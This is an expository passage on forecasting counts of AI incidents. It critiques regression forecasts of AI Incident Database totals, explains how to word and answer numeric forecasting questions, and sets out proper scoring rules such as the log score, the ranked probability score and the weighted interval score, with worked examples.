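Elbashir, Kalupahana and Lübbers (2025) produced the most detailed public forecast of AIID totals. They predicted the number of incidents each year to 2030 and how many would fall into each of seven categories, such as misinformation and malicious use. Their project won first place among more than 35 at a hackathon hosted by the AI safety organisations Apart Research and BlueDot Impact in late 2025.

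For the totals they used Poisson regression, in which the expected count grows by a constant percentage each year. They allowed the trend to change in 2021, when incident numbers began to climb faster, and gave recent years more weight. A simplified version is

ln μ = a + b × year + c × (years since 2021, or zero before then)

where the data determine a, b and c. The growth rate depends on b before 2021 and on b + c afterwards. A second model divided the total among the categories. Elbashir and colleagues then ran many simulations to get 90% intervals. Despite the name of the regression, these simulations used negative binomial variation in growth, so the intervals were wider than a Poisson forecast would give.

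The model was tested on each year from 2022 to 2024 by fitting it only to earlier years and forecasting one year ahead. Its forecasts were compared with a naive baseline, which took the average of the previous three years and scaled it up by average recent growth.

| Year | Incidents in their data | Model's forecast | Model's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | 7 | about 3 |
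| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 29 | 21 |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 11 | 55 |
| Average error | | | 15.7 | 26.4 |

The model has the lower average error only because of 2024, and the baseline was closer in the other two years. The baseline was also easy to beat, because an average of three past years lags behind a series that is growing by half every year. Repeating the previous year's percentage growth would have given 227 for 2024, an error of 12, which is about as good as the model.

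The intervals were tested less rigorously. Elbashir and colleagues adjusted the width until all three outcomes fell inside, so they used the same three years to set the intervals and to check them. At a slightly narrower setting, the 2023 outcome fell outside. Even without this adjustment, three years would be weak evidence that the intervals are accurate. True 90% intervals contain all three outcomes 73% of the time, but 70% intervals also do so 34% of the time.

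The median forecast rises from 302 incidents in 2025 to 438 in 2026, 907 in 2028 and 1,902 in 2030. The 90% interval for 2030 runs from about 1,250 to 2,500. Elbashir and colleagues summarised this as a 6- to 11-fold increase within five years, which is too high because they divided by 215. They called that the 2025 figure, but their table gives it as the total for 2024. From their forecast of 302 for 2025, the increase is about 4- to 8-fold.

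The interval for 2030 also looks too narrow. Reaching its lower end from 302 would take average growth of 33% a year for five years, and reaching its upper end would take 53%. In their data the total grew by 52% in 2023 and 44% in 2024, so the interval roughly amounts to recent growth continuing with little change. Its upper end is only twice its lower end, whereas in FIRST's forecast of software flaws for a single year the upper end is almost four times the lower.

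This model assigns zero probability to a fall in the total, because the program smooths out dips and doesn't let simulated counts decline. Real totals could fall if AI became safer or if the AIID lost staff. Elbashir and colleagues note that one person compiled half of the reports, so a change in that person's workload could change the count. They also acknowledge that growth should level off once most people who will use AI are using it, which the model doesn't allow for.

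The category forecasts have a separate problem. The program mixes each category's predicted share with its historical share and with an equal split among all seven categories. The equal split pulls large categories down and small ones up, which probably explains why malicious use, the category with the largest forecast for 2030, falls from 83 incidents in 2024 to a median forecast of 76 in 2025, while social, economic and environmental harms rise from 4 to 20. The model then forecasts ninefold growth in malicious use by 2030. A regulator deciding which kinds of incidents to prepare for would do better to start from the recent shares.

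### How the forecast has done so far

The forecast of 302 incidents for 2025 was about 17% below the 362 that Stanford HAI reported. The two sources used different snapshots of the database, so the comparison isn't quite fair. The AI Index lists 233 incidents for 2024, while Elbashir and colleagues list 215, possibly because they kept only incidents that already had a category label. Scaling their forecast up by the same ratio gives 327, which is still 10% too low. They also had data for part of 2025, which should have made this forecast easier than the earlier ones.

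The model's forecasts have now been too low four times out of four. That could happen by chance, but the model may react too slowly to accelerating growth. The error also shows why the wider distribution is useful. A count of 362 is 3.5 standard deviations above the mean of 302 under a Poisson forecast, but less than one under a negative binomial forecast with k = 20.

The forecast for 2026 may also be too low. The AI Incident Database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, listed incidents up to number 1697 by late September. That is 336 new entries since the end of January, or about 42 a month. A full year at that pace would add about 500 entries, compared with the forecast of 438. But many of the new entries describe events from earlier years, and more incidents from 2026 will enter the database later, so the final count could be above or below the forecast.

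### Other statistical forecasts

Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, used the OECD monitor's incidents and hazards from January 2018 to October 2024. The monthly total rose from about 20 in 2018 to more than 500 in late 2023 and peaked at 844 in early 2024. They projected the monthly total to 2030 with exponential smoothing, which gives recent months the most weight. The total exceeds 2,500 in their worst case, is about 1,000 in their middle case, and falls below its 2024 level in their best case because of strong regulation. They attach no probabilities to the three cases, and almost any outcome would fit one of them, so the projection is hard to prove wrong and of limited use for planning.

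In the same work, Cebrian and colleagues simulate how a regulator might handle incoming reports. They assume that reports arrive as independent Poisson processes, with averages of 25 a month from the public, 12 from organised testing events and 5 from experts. The monthly total averages 42, with a standard deviation of 6.5. A sudden doubling, like the one at the Loss of Control Observatory, would almost never happen in this simulation. A real regulator that based its staffing on this model would have too few staff in the months with the most reports.

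Abraham and colleagues' April 2026 forecast for self-driving cars was 0.8 incidents a month, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 2.5. A count can't be negative, and they recognise that a model designed for counts would be better. A Poisson distribution with the same mean would give an interval from 0 to 3.

For deepfakes they used three models, and the results barely resemble one another:

| Model | Deepfake incidents a month | 95% interval |
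|---|---|---|
| ARIMA, which projects from recent values and errors | 8.8 | 5 to 12 |
| Prophet, which extends the trend | 16.4 | 12 to 21 |
| Gaussian process, a smooth curve that returns towards the average | 2.6 | 0 to 6 |

The last two intervals don't overlap. Each interval assumes its model is right, so it leaves out the possibility that the model is wrong. Abraham and colleagues give the average of the three models, 9.3 a month, as a central estimate and recommend planning for several scenarios. Someone who needs a single predictive distribution could instead weight the three models equally. The resulting mixture has a standard deviation of about 6, and roughly nine-tenths of its variance comes from the disagreement between the models.

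## Asking people for a rate

A statistical model projects a count from its past values, so it can't account for a chatbot that launches next month or a law that takes effect in the spring, but people and language models that read the news can. Asking them for a number takes more care than asking for a yes or no, because the question has to define what counts as one event and forecasters have to show how sure they are.

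"Are chatbots driving people to self-harm?" doesn't work as a forecasting question, because two people could agree on every fact and still answer differently. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, offer a template called SORT for making such questions countable. It has the form "Among S that O, how many R per T?" Their version of the chatbot question looks like this:

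| Part | Meaning | Chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject (S) | Who or what is at risk | Conversations between US users and AI chatbots |
| Opportunity (O) | What exposes them to harm | The user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Risk event (R) | The harm to count | The chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them |
| Timeframe (T) | The period | One calendar year |

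The subject and opportunity together define the exposure, so the answer can be a rate per conversation as well as a count. Someone who cares most about children could make teenagers the subject and count people instead of conversations. A question can be too specific, though. If it is about teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help, many database entries will match only part of it, because they describe an adult or a suicide attempt. Mengesha and colleagues take a high ratio of partial to full matches as a sign that the question may need to be broader.

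### What the wording has to fix

To make the chatbot question a forecasting question, the writer has to choose a resolution source and then say exactly how to read it.

One difficulty is deciding what to count, because counts of entries and counts of conversations can differ greatly even when they come from the same database. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model search the AIID for matches, and it found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Two of the 2025 entries covered huge numbers of users or chatbots, so the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025.

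Forecasters also need to know where to find the figure. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many global victims of data-leaking ransomware will there be* (2025), from a project that has since closed, is a good example. It specifies which website to visit, which archive folder to open and which PDF to download, and adds that the total is usually on the second slide.

Filters need the same care. Roche's question about healthcare incidents counts whatever AIM labels "Healthcare, drugs, and biotechnology", and software assigns the labels. On May 13, 2026, AIM put a story about delusions after heavy ChatGPT use under healthcare. It put another story from that day, which included a student's fatal overdose after ChatGPT gave drug advice, under consumer services. The OECD's *Study Finds ChatGPT Health AI Fails in Emergency Medical Triage* (2026), a February entry, records a study of a health chatbot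 as an incident. Forecasters who answered Roche's question were therefore predicting how the software would label events as well as the events themselves.

Dates also cause trouble because the new AIID entries that Atherton lists each quarter include older events. A question about events in a period can't be settled until most late entries have arrived, while one about entries added in that period can be settled at once, though its answer depends partly on how busy the editors were. Either is fine if the question writer specifies which is being counted and the date on which someone will read the total. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many AI scientific publications will be published by EU institutions* (2022) stopped taking forecasts at the end of 2022 and scheduled the reading of the total for April 2023 to allow for slow reporting. Roche's question uses the OECD's chart "once chart data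 for May 2026 are available", which could mean early June, when some stories from late May might still be missing.

The source may also change its method. Under another of Roche's questions on Good Judgment Open, forecasters will get further instructions if the source changes how it presents its data. The organisers would then decide how to handle the change after people have forecast. A rule written in advance is better, especially for a monitor whose count could jump overnight if the OECD replaced the language model that sorts its news.

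An AIID question that settles these points might read: "How many separate incident numbers will the AI Incident Database list on April 1, 2028, for 2027 events in which a chatbot encouraged a US user to self-harm? Two named reviewers will decide which entries match. Later additions don't count, and the question is void if the database changes its rules for splitting or merging incidents." The wording is clumsy, but two people using it to count incidents would probably get the same number.

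### Choosing a form of answer

Forecasters have predicted the FBI's yearly total of reported cybercrime losses through several kinds of question. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the total monetary value of victim losses* (2019) offered ranges, and the total fell between $3.5 billion and $4.5 billion. Good Judgment Open's *Will the total monetary value of victim losses* (2022) asked only whether the total would reach $9 billion, up from $6.9 billion the year before. The crowd's final forecast was 81%, and the total came to $10.3 billion.

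The crowd was right, but its 81% forecast doesn't show what total it expected. The forecast implies a median of about $10.7 billion if the crowd's typical error was 20%, or about $12.8 billion if it was 40%. A reader can't tell which error is right, so the forecast is of little use to anyone whose decision depends on a figure other than $9 billion.

Forecasters can give a probability for each of several ranges, or bins, so that the probabilities add up to 100%. This format is easy to fill in, but the choice of bins can suggest an answer. Psychologists call this partition dependence. People tend to start from an even split across the ranges and adjust too little. If a question writer divides "more than 200" into three ranges, forecasters will usually give more probability to totals above 200. They may also assume that the writer put the most likely answer in the middle.

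An open-ended range can hide most of the forecast. In RAND's question about European AI publications, the top range was "3,000 or more", and the crowd's final forecast gave it 84%. The outcome was in that range, but the forecast doesn't show whether the crowd expected 3,100 publications or 10,000. RAND's ransomware question had better ranges. There were 198, 398 and 449 victims in past Augusts, and 965 in March 2025. The crowd put 82% on 450 to 549 victims for August 2025, and the outcome was in that range. But August was over by the time the question closed, so forecasters may have seen much of the data.

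Quantiles avoid fixed ranges. The forecaster gives numbers that the total has, for example, a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of falling below. Swift Centre's *UK Ransomware forecasts* give a central estimate of 341 attacks, with an 80% interval from 276 to 431. A Poisson forecast with that mean would have an interval of only about 317 to 365, so the forecasters clearly allowed for uncertainty about the rate. A negative binomial distribution with k = 36 would give roughly the same interval as theirs. The most common problem with quantiles is that people choose intervals that are too narrow. An 80% interval also doesn't show how bad the worst cases could be, because it is the same whether the forecaster's 99th percentile is 500 or 5,000.

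On Metaculus, a forecasting site, people can describe a whole distribution by shaping a curve. The curve can have two separate peaks, for example if a new safeguard will either work well or fail completely. However, the site has to choose the range of the axis, which can suggest an answer just as bins do. The difference between 1% and 0.1% is also too small to see on a curve.

Whole distributions also preserve disagreement when someone combines forecasts. Suppose one forecaster expects 100 incidents and another expects 200, each give or take 10. Averaging their quantiles gives a forecast of 150, give or take 10, which both of them think is almost certainly wrong. Averaging their probabilities gives a forecast with two peaks, at 100 and 200. Metaculus (2026) averages probabilities for numeric questions.

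The last form splits the count into exposure and a rate. A forecaster might expect robotaxis to drive 200 million miles next year and have three crashes per million miles, which makes 600 crashes. Different people can forecast the two parts, and when the total turns out wrong, they can see which part caused the error. Suppose the mileage could be off by a factor of 1.5 and the crash rate by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, the square root of the sum of the squared logarithms of these factors is the logarithm of the combined factor. That factor is about 2.2, which gives a range of 270 to 1,340 crashes. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends gives 200 to 1,800, which is too wide because both parts are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction at once.

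The errors may not be independent. A company that expands only when its cars are safe will tend to have low crash rates in years with high mileage, which narrows the range further. If the question is resolved using a news database, the forecaster also has to multiply by the share of crashes the database records.

### Forecasting healthcare incidents

Good Judgment Open's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026), the page for Roche's question, gives monthly figures as well as the totals of 59 and 103. From February to May, AIM recorded 9, 15, 17 and 18 healthcare events in 2024, then 18, 26, 27 and 32 in 2025. These are enough for three simple forecasts for 2026:

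- If nothing changes from the previous spring, the total is 103.
- If every month matches May 2025, the total is 4 × 32 = 128.
- If the total grows by as much as it did the year before, it is 103 × 103/59, or about 180.

Each forecast falls in a different range of Roche's question. The second falls in 105 to 134, the range the crowd thought most likely on the first day. A forecaster would expect a count in that range if the monthly count had stopped growing in May 2025. If it grew as it had the previous year, it would land in the top range, to which the crowd gave only 2%.

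Someone with no idea which of the three was best could weight them equally. The right-hand column below shows the result, using a negative binomial distribution around each forecast with k = 50, which means the rate is uncertain by about 14%.

| Healthcare incidents and hazards | Crowd on the first day | Equal mix of three forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 75 | 0% | 2% |
| 75 to 104 | 7% | 21% |
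| 105 to 134 | 72.5% | 32% |
| 135 to 164 | 18.5% | 20% |
| 165 or more | 2% | 25% |

The equal weights are arbitrary, but the crowd's 2% still looks too low. AIM's high count for all industries in January was a reason to expect more healthcare incidents. The crowd's distribution was also about as narrow in the middle as a Poisson forecast, even though the series had been growing fast.

In the crowd's defence, the OECD's chart also showed the months from June 2025 to January 2026, which the question's background didn't mention. Anyone who looked them up had much better evidence than two spring totals, and may have seen that growth had slowed. Forecasters could also revise their answers until the end of May, as the monthly figures came in.

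The prizes may have affected the answers too. According to Good Judgment Open's *Roche AI Challenge 2026* (2026), people had to answer every question in the challenge to earn any badge, which encourages quick guesses on unfamiliar topics. The best 5% of forecasters won a place at a webinar with Roche's leaders. Forecasters can have a better chance of finishing that high with a bold forecast than with an honest one, since a cautious distribution rarely comes first.

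### Cybercrime losses in two possible futures

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel to forecast the same FBI series up to 2031. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid-progress scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Year | Median forecast, slow progress | Median forecast, rapid progress |
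|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Asking about both scenarios shows how much the experts think AI matters, and a reader who disagrees with them about the pace of AI can use the column for the scenario that seems more likely. In the rapid scenario, the experts gave a one in four chance of losses of $93 billion or more in 2031. The gap between that figure and the median is about as large as the gap between the two scenarios, so losses would still be very uncertain even if we knew how fast AI will progress.

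Losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. The median expert's forecasts imply slower growth to 2031, at 14% a year with slow AI progress and 22% with rapid progress, even though the rapid scenario includes superhuman AI. If losses kept growing at the recent pace, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. The experts may have had good reasons to expect slower growth, such as better fraud detection or a limit to how much criminals can steal, but they may also have underestimated how quickly steady percentage growth compounds.

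The figures for 2026, the first year, also look odd. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, yet the forecasts already differ by $6 billion. Fast progress by 2030 would probably begin earlier, which could explain some of the gap. Some experts may simply have put a higher number in every box of the rapid column. Only one of the two columns can be compared with what actually happens, and if AI ends up somewhere between the scenarios, it won't be clear how to score either.

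### How well people forecast numbers

Early crowd forecasts of numeric questions about AI were poor. By July 2021, 16 such questions had resolved on Metaculus, and 14 of the answers were outside the range to which the crowd gave a 50% chance. If the ranges had been the right width and the questions independent, the chance of 14 or more misses would have been about one in 500. On yes/no questions about AI from the same period, the crowd was about as accurate as it expected to be. The two numeric answers inside the range were both counts of papers published on a topic in a given year, which forecasters could extrapolate from earlier years.

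A larger tournament, however, suggests that counts are not easier to forecast than other numbers. The funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress in 2019, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyses the 69 that had resolved. About 70% of the forecasts did better than spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range, but the average score was well below Metaculus's usual average for numeric questions. Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks and overestimated the number of publications. Prieto suggests that publication counts over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on real growth. AI incident counts have a similar problem, because a database's editors add incidents on their own schedule.

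Prieto also found that when forecasts were too high, the true value was more likely to be below the forecast's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. Results were also mixed in a 2022 cybersecurity forecasting tournament described by Lawfare, where three numeric forecasts were fairly close and three were not.

More recently, in the first months of 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots on 99 questions. The bots' head-to-head score was −1.25, where a negative number means the professionals did better. That difference could easily be due to chance. In the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −20.

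| Type of question | Bots' score, second quarter of 2025 | Bots' score, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | −14.8 | −2.5 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.0 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.5 |

Metaculus notes that the professionals' lead used to be larger on numeric and multiple-choice questions. By early 2026 the bots were slightly ahead on numeric questions. There were only 21 of those, so the lead means little, but an improvement of 27 points in a year is harder to dismiss. The score only compares the two teams, so it doesn't show whether either team's ranges were wide enough.

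### Overconfident models and growth that stops

Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, tested whether language models give wide enough ranges. They asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions with numerical answers, and let them search a collection of news articles first. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave intervals that contained the answer 79% of the time, and the worst, DeepSeek v3.2, 62%. If the errors followed a bell curve around the middle of each interval, Gemini's intervals would have needed to be about 30% wider, and DeepSeek's almost 90% wider, to contain the answer as often as they should.

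Coverage was above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10, and below 65% for most when it was over 100,000. A yearly AIID total is in the hundreds, a range where the models did relatively well on a score that combines interval width and accuracy. The wording of the question also mattered. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.4 for an interval without specifying a confidence level, coverage fell from 75% to 68%.

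Newer models generally had better coverage than older ones from the same company, so today's models may have better intervals than these. But in *Is Capability a Liability?*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found a kind of series on which more capable models did worse. They simulated 50 epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until health measures brought them down. They showed language models the first 60 steps as plain numbers and asked for quantiles up to 210 steps ahead. The correlation between a model's general ability and its accuracy was −0.62, where 1 would mean that more capable models always did better and −1 that they always did worse. When the series grew in a straight line before falling, the correlation was +0.61.

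The more capable models were better at recognising exponential growth and put their upper quantiles much higher, while their lower quantiles stayed about the same. When growth stopped, those upper quantiles were far too high. The same thing happened with 1,339 real measles outbreaks in US states from 1928 to 1962. More capable models gave better forecasts two weeks ahead (a correlation of +0.64 between capability and forecast quality) and worse ones 20 weeks ahead (−0.41).

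Telling the models what the numbers represented helped in some cases. The more capable models again did better when they were given the country and start date of a COVID-19 outbreak, but context made no difference for hyperinflation. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise prices in 1980s Brazil, yet its median forecasts were about seven million times too high. A general reminder that the trend might not continue didn't help in either case.

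Yes/no questions can miss this fault. If the question is whether cases will exceed 1,000, a model that expects 2,000 and one that expects two billion can give the same answer. Merrill and colleagues scored forecasts from a simulated strategy game in two ways. The more capable models did better on yes/no scores, but they did worse at long range on a score for the whole distribution.

Forecasts of AI incidents could be too high because the counts have been growing by about half each year and that growth could stop. Merrill and colleagues did not find this problem with influenza, whose outbreaks rise less steeply than those of measles. The error grows with the length of the forecast. If the AIID's growth of 55% a year ended tomorrow, a forecast that continued it would be 55% too high after one year and about nine times the actual count after five. A language model is therefore probably safe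 to use for next year's total, but its upper quantiles for 2031 need to be checked against what could limit growth, such as the number of editors.

### Panels of experts

Some rates have no past counts to extrapolate, such as how often criminals will attack with an AI tool that doesn't exist yet. Researchers can then ask experts for the parts of the rate. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks with the same basic structure:

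yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The first three terms give the rate of successful attacks. As a made-up example, 50 criminal groups that each try 20 times a year and succeed 5% of the time will carry out 50 successful attacks a year. If each of the three numbers could be off by a factor of 2 and the errors are independent, the rate could be off by a factor of 3.3, giving a range of about 15 to 166 attacks a year.

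For one of the nine models, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would change each term, depending on how well the AI did on hacking benchmarks. They used a Delphi process, in which experts answer separately, discuss their disagreements and answer again. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or attempts, than about the chance of success, partly because a probability can't exceed 100% and a number of attackers has no obvious upper limit. The disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks became harder.

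Murray and colleagues also used language models as substitute experts. The models' probabilities were close to the human experts', but their estimates of AI's effect on quantities were often much lower, and they were more certain. This suggests that replacing a human panel with language models will give a lower and narrower forecast of the rate. It doesn't show that the humans were better, because nobody knows the right answers. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and see more value in showing where experts disagree. The experts disagreed most about how many people attack and how often, and good incident reports could help settle both questions.

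A panel can also follow a more formal method. In the Sheffield framework, experts first give their own distributions, then discuss them with a facilitator and agree on one that an impartial observer might hold after hearing the discussion. This process produces a single forecast, but a confident speaker can sway the group. In Cooke's method, named after the risk analyst Roger Cooke, experts give quantiles for test quantities whose true values only the organisers know. Experts whose ranges are accurate and reasonably narrow get more weight in the final forecast.

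Cooke's method suits AI incidents because the databases can supply plenty of test questions. An organiser could ask how many AIID entries from last March involved voice cloning, which few experts would know without looking it up. An expert who does well on such questions may still be poor at forecasting an attack that has never happened, so the weights are most trustworthy when the test questions resemble the real one. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that a panel give no estimate if the experts can't agree or if their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

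## Scoring forecasts of counts

Cooke's method gives more weight to experts with good records, so its users need to measure how good each forecast was. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reports that most recent work treats that number as a penalty, so lower is better.

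Suppose a forecaster believes that the count follows a distribution q but reports a distribution p. Write S(p, q) for the penalty that this forecaster should expect. The rule is proper if

S(q, q) ≤ S(p, q)

for every p and q, which means that nobody can expect to gain by misreporting. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p and q are the same, so that any misreporting makes the expected penalty worse.

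Many intuitive scoring rules fail this test. Suppose forecasters earn one point for each percentage point they gave to the range containing the actual count. The crowd's first-day forecast for healthcare incidents gave 0%, 7%, 72.5%, 18.5% and 2% to its five ranges. A forecaster who believes those figures and reports them can expect 56.5 points. Reporting 100% for the middle range raises the expected score to 72.5 points, so the rule rewards forecasters for overstating their certainty.

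Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, tested a version of this rule on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast combined five runs of a weather model, but the runs were too similar, and typical errors were about 1.55 times the spread between them. Four proper rules gave their best scores when Gneiting and Raftery multiplied the spread by 1.6 to 2.4. The points rule gave its best score when they multiplied the spread by 0.05, which would have made the already overconfident forecasts far more overconfident.

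### Why a single number is not enough

The simplest way to score a count forecast is to ask for one number and measure how far off it was. The best number to give is then the median. Raising a guess by one incident makes the error smaller if the count turns out higher than the guess and larger if it doesn't, so raising it reduces the expected error only while the count is more likely than not to be higher.

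The median can mislead anyone planning for bursts. If an office gets 10 reports in four months out of five and 60 in the fifth, the median is 10 but the mean is 20. Forecasters who minimise absolute error will forecast 10 every month, and the office will receive about twice as many reports over the year as they forecast. Under squared error, the best forecast is the mean, but a forecast of 20 reports a month still doesn't show that some months will bring 60.

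Both measures also ignore how sure the forecaster was. Suppose two forecasters both expected 302 AIID incidents in 2025, one using a Poisson distribution and the other a negative binomial distribution with k = 20. The actual count was 362, so both missed by 60. But the Poisson forecaster had put the chance of at least 362 incidents below one in 2,000, while the other had put it at about one in five.

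### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score depends on the probability that the forecast gave to what happened:

log penalty = −ln p(n)

Here n is the count that occurred and p(n) is the probability the forecaster gave it. The penalty is zero if that probability was 100%, and it rises by 0.69 each time the probability halves.

The proof that this score is proper needs only the fact that ln x is never more than x − 1, and equals it only when x = 1. For a forecaster who believes q, the extra penalty expected from reporting p is

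S(p, q) − S(q, q) = Σ q(n) × ln(q(n)/p(n)) = −Σ q(n) × ln(p(n)/q(n))

where the sums cover every count that q considers possible. Replacing the last logarithm with p(n)/q(n) − 1 can only make the expression smaller, so

S(p, q) − S(q, q) ≥ Σ q(n) − Σ p(n) ≥ 0

The final step holds because the q(n) sum to 1 and the p(n) sum to at most 1. The extra penalty is zero only if p(n) = q(n) for every count n, so the score is strictly proper. Statisticians call this penalty the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

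The difference between two forecasts' log penalties is the log of the ratio of the probabilities they gave the outcome. For the AIID's 362 incidents, the Poisson forecaster's penalty is 9.5 and the negative binomial forecaster's is 5.7. The difference of 3.8 means that the negative binomial forecast gave the outcome about 44 times as much probability. Penalties can be added across independent questions because the probabilities multiply.

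The main practical problem is a forecast of zero probability. The crowd gave a 0% chance of fewer than 75 healthcare incidents. If the count had been below 75, the penalty would have been infinite, and the average would have stayed infinite however good later forecasts were. The 0% may have been rounded down from a small probability such as 0.4%, for which the penalty would have been 5.5.

The US flu forecasting contest FluSight capped the logarithmic score's penalty at 10, but Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, point out that a capped score is no longer proper. The harm here is small, because a forecaster gains by reporting zero only for outcomes less likely than about 1 in 8,100. Below that level, the benefit of shifting probability to other outcomes outweighs the added risk from the capped penalty. Organisers can avoid the problem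 by requiring forecasters to put at least, say, 0.1% on every range, which limits the penalty to 6.9.

Until the 2018/19 season, FluSight also gave credit for probability placed on ranges near the correct one. This adjustment was worse, and Bracher and colleagues note that it is also improper. Suppose credit extends one range either way, and a forecaster thinks three neighbouring ranges are equally likely. Reporting those probabilities honestly brings an average penalty of 0.27, while putting 100% on the middle range brings no penalty, whichever of the three occurs.

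### Giving credit for near misses

The log score does not depend on how far the misplaced probability was from the actual count. A forecaster who gave 18.5% to the range from 135 to 164 gets a penalty of 1.69 if the count lands there, whether the remaining probability was on a neighboring range or at the far end of the scale.

The ranked probability score (RPS) does take distance into account. It treats the forecast as a set of yes/no forecasts, one for each possible threshold, and adds up their squared errors:

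RPS = Σ (F(x) − 1{n ≤ x})²

F(x) is the forecast probability of a count of x or fewer. The term 1{n ≤ x} is 1 if the actual count was x or fewer and 0 otherwise. Each squared error is a Brier score, a standard penalty for yes/no forecasts. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) replaces the sum with an integral to handle quantities that aren't whole numbers.

For the healthcare forecast, the thresholds are the four boundaries between ranges. The crowd gave probabilities of 0%, 7%, 79.5% and 98% that the count would fall below each boundary, in ascending order. If the count lands in the fourth range, it is above the first three boundaries and below the last, so the RPS is 0² + 0.07² + 0.795² + (1 − 0.98)², or about 0.64.

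| Where the count lands | Crowd's probability | Log penalty | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 75 | 0% | infinite | 1.91 |
| 75 to 104 | 7% | 2.66 | 0.91 |
| 105 to 134 | 72.5% | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 135 to 164 | 18.5% | 1.69 | 0.64 |
| 165 or more | 2% | 3.91 | 1.60 |

Suppose another forecaster also gave 18.5% to the fourth range but put 72.5% on fewer than 75 incidents and 0% on 105 to 134. If the count lands in the fourth range, both forecasts get a log penalty of 1.69. The second forecast's RPS is 1.79, almost three times the crowd's, because it put most of its probability further from the correct range.

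When a forecast gives a separate probability for every possible count, the ranked probability score (RPS) is measured in incidents, which makes it easy to explain. If a forecaster gives one number with complete certainty, the RPS equals the absolute error, so people can compare single-number forecasts with full distributions. For the AI Incident Database (AIID) in 2025, the RPS is about 50 incidents for the Poisson forecast and 38 for the negative binomial, while a single-number forecast of 302 scores 60.

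The main weakness of the RPS is that it adds little penalty when a forecast gives a rare surge far too low a probability. Suppose the crowd had given 165 or more incidents 0.01% instead of 2%, with the difference going to the range below. If the surge came, the RPS would rise only from 1.60 to 1.64, while the log penalty would rise from 3.91 to 9.21. Someone who uses forecasts to prepare for unusual months should probably use the log score, because the difference between 1 in 50 and 1 in 10,000 matters for that purpose.

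### Scoring a mean or a few quantiles

Some forecasters give only a mean and a standard deviation. The Dawid–Sebastiani score needs nothing else:

DSS = ((n − μ)/σ)² + 2 ln σ

The first term measures the error in standard deviations, and the second penalizes vague forecasts. If the count's true mean is m and its true standard deviation is s, the expected score is (s² + (m − μ)²)/σ² + 2 ln σ, which is lowest when μ = m and σ = s.

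Both terms are necessary. *Predictive Model Assessment with Proper Scoring Rules*, from the documentation for the statistics package tscount, also lists the first term as a score on its own, but a forecaster could bring that score close to zero by claiming an enormous standard deviation. Gneiting and Raftery describe a rule with the opposite flaw. It adds the squared error to the forecast's variance, so a forecaster does best by claiming no uncertainty.

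| Score for the AIID's 362 incidents in 2025 | Poisson, mean 302 | Negative binomial, mean 302, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error of the mean | 60 | 60 |
| Log penalty | 9.5 | 5.7 |
| RPS | 50 | 38 |
| Dawid–Sebastiani | 17.6 | 9.2 |

The wider negative binomial forecast can score worse than the Poisson forecast. If the count had been exactly 302, the log penalty would have been 5.2 for the negative binomial and 3.8 for the Poisson.

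The Dawid–Sebastiani score is the same for any two forecasts with the same mean and standard deviation. A forecaster who thinks 10 and 50 incidents are equally likely, and that no other count is possible, gets the same score as one who expects about 30, give or take 20, even if the count turns out to be 30. This is why the score, though proper, is not strictly proper for full distributions.

For quantiles, forecasters can use the weighted interval score (WIS). It starts with a score for one interval from l to u, which should contain the count with probability 1 − α:

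interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the count falls outside)

An 80% interval has α = 0.2, so each incident outside it costs as much as making the interval 10 incidents wider. The WIS combines K intervals with the median m:

WIS = [½ × |n − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × interval scoreₖ] / (K + ½)

The Swift Centre's ransomware forecast has a median of 341 and an 80% interval from 276 to 431. A Poisson forecast with the same median has an 80% interval from 317 to 365. If there are 350 attacks, the WIS is 13.3 for the wider forecast and 6.2 for the narrower one. If there are 441, it is 50.3 for the wider forecast and 87.2 for the narrower one. The score is the sum of penalties for width, for forecasting too high and for forecasting too low, so forecasters can see what worsened their score.

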